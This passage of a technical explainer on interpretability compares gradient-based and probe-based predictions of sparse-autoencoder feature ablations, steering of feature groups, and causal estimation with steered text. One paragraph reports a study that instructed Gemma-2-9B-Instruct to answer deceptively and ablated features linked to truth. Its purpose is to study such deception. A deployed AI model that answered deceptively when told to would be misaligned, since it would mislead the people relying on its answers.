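Here $\Delta$ is the change to the activations, $\nabla F$ is the gradient of the output, and the average is over texts. If the output rises by 0.02 per unit along a feature's direction and the feature has a value of 5, the predicted effect of ablating it is −0.1.

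Guo and colleagues tested such predictions on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with one SAE for each model. The eleven tasks included naming a country's language, giving the last letter of a word and adding two numbers. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer. They selected features on 7,063 prompts using FDFI, a measure of importance that allows for correlations between features, with a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. They used 1,755 other prompts to measure effects.

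They then ablated the features one at a time and compared the results with two predictions. One came from the gradient. The other came from a linear probe, here a regression of the output on how far the last token's activation points in the feature's direction. Errors are in standard deviations of the log-probability:

| Model | Right direction, gradient | Right direction, probe | Average error, gradient | Average error, probe |
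|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The percentages cover only ablations that had some effect, and they count a prediction of no change as wrong, so the probe's score of below 50% doesn't show that it usually got the direction wrong. The probe predicts no change whenever the feature is inactive on the last token, even if the feature was active earlier in the prompt. In a separate breakdown by feature and task, the probe and the gradient agreed on direction in 217 of the 331 cases (66%) where both predicted a noticeable effect. Probes that averaged over all the tokens almost never missed features that were active only earlier in the prompt, but they still disagreed with the gradient about direction in 16% to 54% of cases, depending on the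 model.

The gradient is only an approximation too, because it describes small changes. On the two Gemma models, the predicted and actual effects of ablation correlated at only 0.60 and 0.57. When Guo and colleagues steered FDFI's features by five times their highest activation, the prediction was off by more than half for most of them. The gradient can even be less accurate than the probe, as can be shown with one of the paper's own examples. In it, an activation $x$ is 0 on half the texts and 2 on the rest, and the output is $x^2/4$. Setting the activation to zero everywhere lowers the average output by 0.5, as the probe predicts, but the gradient predicts a fall of 1.

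### The "Turkish" example

Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". FDFI selected 39 features for this task. Ablating the top-ranked feature raised the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this changed the activations only a quarter as much. The gradient predicted both results closely.

Guo and colleagues chose this example after they had seen their overall results. They required a task on which features selected by gradient had beaten FDFI's, and only one case qualified. The contrast was also weaker on the two other prompts they show, where ablating the 23rd feature raised the probability of "Arabic" for Lebanon by 1.4 percentage points and of "Italian" for Italy by 0.7.

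A broader, more informative comparison covered 28 combinations of model and task. In all 28, sets of up to ten features chosen by gradient had larger ablation effects on held-out prompts than sets chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe coefficients. Some advantage is expected because the gradient sets were chosen to maximise the effect that the test measured. The gradient sets also had larger effects than FDFI's sets in 23 of the 28, but the confidence interval for the average difference included zero.

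In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gap on another task. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, then ranked its features by gradient and by how closely they aligned with a probe for truth. On held-out statements, ablating features that ranked high on both lists changed 12.2% of the answers. Features that ranked high only for the probe changed 8.5%, and random features changed 1.0%. Association therefore helped narrow the search, though it was a poor guide to the size of an effect. The ablations didn't make the model more honest. In one test, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", whether or not "False" was correct.

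### Intervening on groups

A group of features can matter even if none of its members does alone. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied three features in a small Qwen3 model, with labels about philosophy of mind, disclaimers about being an AI, and wonder at the cosmos. The model could still write a recipe or explain how to change a tyre when they suppressed any one of the features, but when they suppressed all three, it wrote sentences with placeholders instead of content.

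Suppressing three features disturbs the activations more than suppressing one, so the random directions used for comparison were matched to cause the same disturbance. Placeholder text appeared in 7 of 72 completions with the three features suppressed and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions. An analyst who ablates the members of a Meta-Feature one at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that the group has no effect. The group's effect may also differ from what its label describes, since these three labels have no apparent connection to recipes or tyres.

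### When the reader model did not write the text

These experiments require the weights of the model that produced the behaviour and an SAE for that model. In the Diplomacy study, ablating a feature in Gemma, the reader model, would not change Qwen3's messages. Gemma's gradients wouldn't explain Qwen3's moves either, because Qwen3 didn't use Gemma's activations to choose them. With headlines written by people, there is no model to intervene on.

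An analyst could train an SAE on Qwen3, whose weights are public, and look for a similar feature there, but couldn't do this with a closed model such as Grok-4. Without an SAE trained on the model itself, the analyst has to change the text, the prompt or the training. Yan and colleagues changed the prompt by giving an untrained agent ten behaviours to imitate, and Bhalla and colleagues changed the preference data and the reward.

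### Using features to write altered texts

In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) use features to change text. One of their datasets contains public comments at council meetings in California, rated for civility. They look for features that distinguish civil comments from uncivil ones, and choose some by hand as hypotheses about what makes a comment seem civil. They then have a language model write replies to the comments while steering one feature at 25 different strengths. A researcher could show people randomly chosen replies and compare their reactions.

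Random assignment alone can't isolate the effect of one property, because steering rarely changes only one. In one example, Feldman and colleagues steered a feature for insults while Qwen2.5 replied to a resident who wanted to ban leaf blowers. Without steering, the reply supported the ban. With moderate steering, it was still polite but raised objections, and with strong steering it insulted the resident and dismissed the proposal. If readers disliked the last reply, we couldn't tell whether they disliked the insults or the opposition to the ban.

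The usual remedy is to compare replies that are otherwise alike, with a text embedding as the measure of likeness. But the embedding also captures how insulting a reply is, so it almost perfectly predicts whether the reply is in the insulting group or the polite one. Insulting replies then have no polite counterparts to compare them with, a problem that statisticians call a violation of positivity. To avoid it, Feldman and colleagues first remove the information about the group. They predict each number $x_j$ in the embedding from the group $T$ and keep only the remainder:

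$$\tilde{x}_j = x_j - \hat{x}_j(T)$$

They tested this on replies from three language models, using simulated reader reactions and a true average effect of 5. When they controlled for the full embeddings, the estimate was off by about 4 on average. With the adjusted embeddings, it was off by 1.2 to 1.6, depending on the language model. These averages exclude features that responded poorly to steering. For such features in Qwen2.5, the average error was 379. A simpler adjustment, which drops only the embedding's main dimension of variation, had an average error of 0.8 for them.

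The simulation shows that the adjustment helps with positivity, but not that it removes confounding like that in the leaf-blower replies. Feldman and colleagues computed the simulated reactions from the adjusted embeddings, so nothing the adjustment removed could affect them. Real readers would react to the whole text. Suppose an insult lowers a reader's rating by 1 point and opposing the ban lowers it by 2, and that 80% of insulting replies oppose the ban but only 30% of polite ones do. The average ratings differ by 1 + 2 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 2 points. The adjustment subtracts each group's average, which removes the difference in opposition from the controls, so the estimated effect of insults stays at 2 points instead of falling to 1.

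Feldman and colleagues prove that the bias is at most $2L\delta$, where $L$ is how strongly the text's other properties affect the outcome and $\delta$ is how much those properties still differ between the groups after controlling for the adjusted embeddings. In the leaf-blower example, $\delta$ would be large. A researcher could control for this confounder by recording which side each reply takes, then comparing insulting and polite replies on the same side.

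### Choosing the intervention

The hypothesis that an agent's imperial persona becomes more common during training needs no intervention, only fair measurement and new training runs. A causal hypothesis needs an experiment that changes the supposed cause, with a control that is as similar as possible in other respects:

| Supposed cause | Example | What to change | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A property of the text | Mentioning surprise gets a headline more clicks | Rewrite headlines to mention surprise, and show the versions to readers at random | Rewrites that don't mention surprise |
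| A statement in the prompt | A model gives more formal definitions when told that it is under evaluation | Add that statement | A neutral statement of the same length |
| The agent's own behaviour | Ultimatums help the agent win territory | Instruct the agent to use ultimatums | Equally long instructions about something else |
| The reward or training data | A reward for messages leads to duplicate diary entries | Train several agents without that reward | Several agents trained with it |
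| A feature inside the model | A Gemma feature makes "Turkish" less likely | Ablate and steer it in Gemma, alone and with related features | Random directions that disturb the activations equally |
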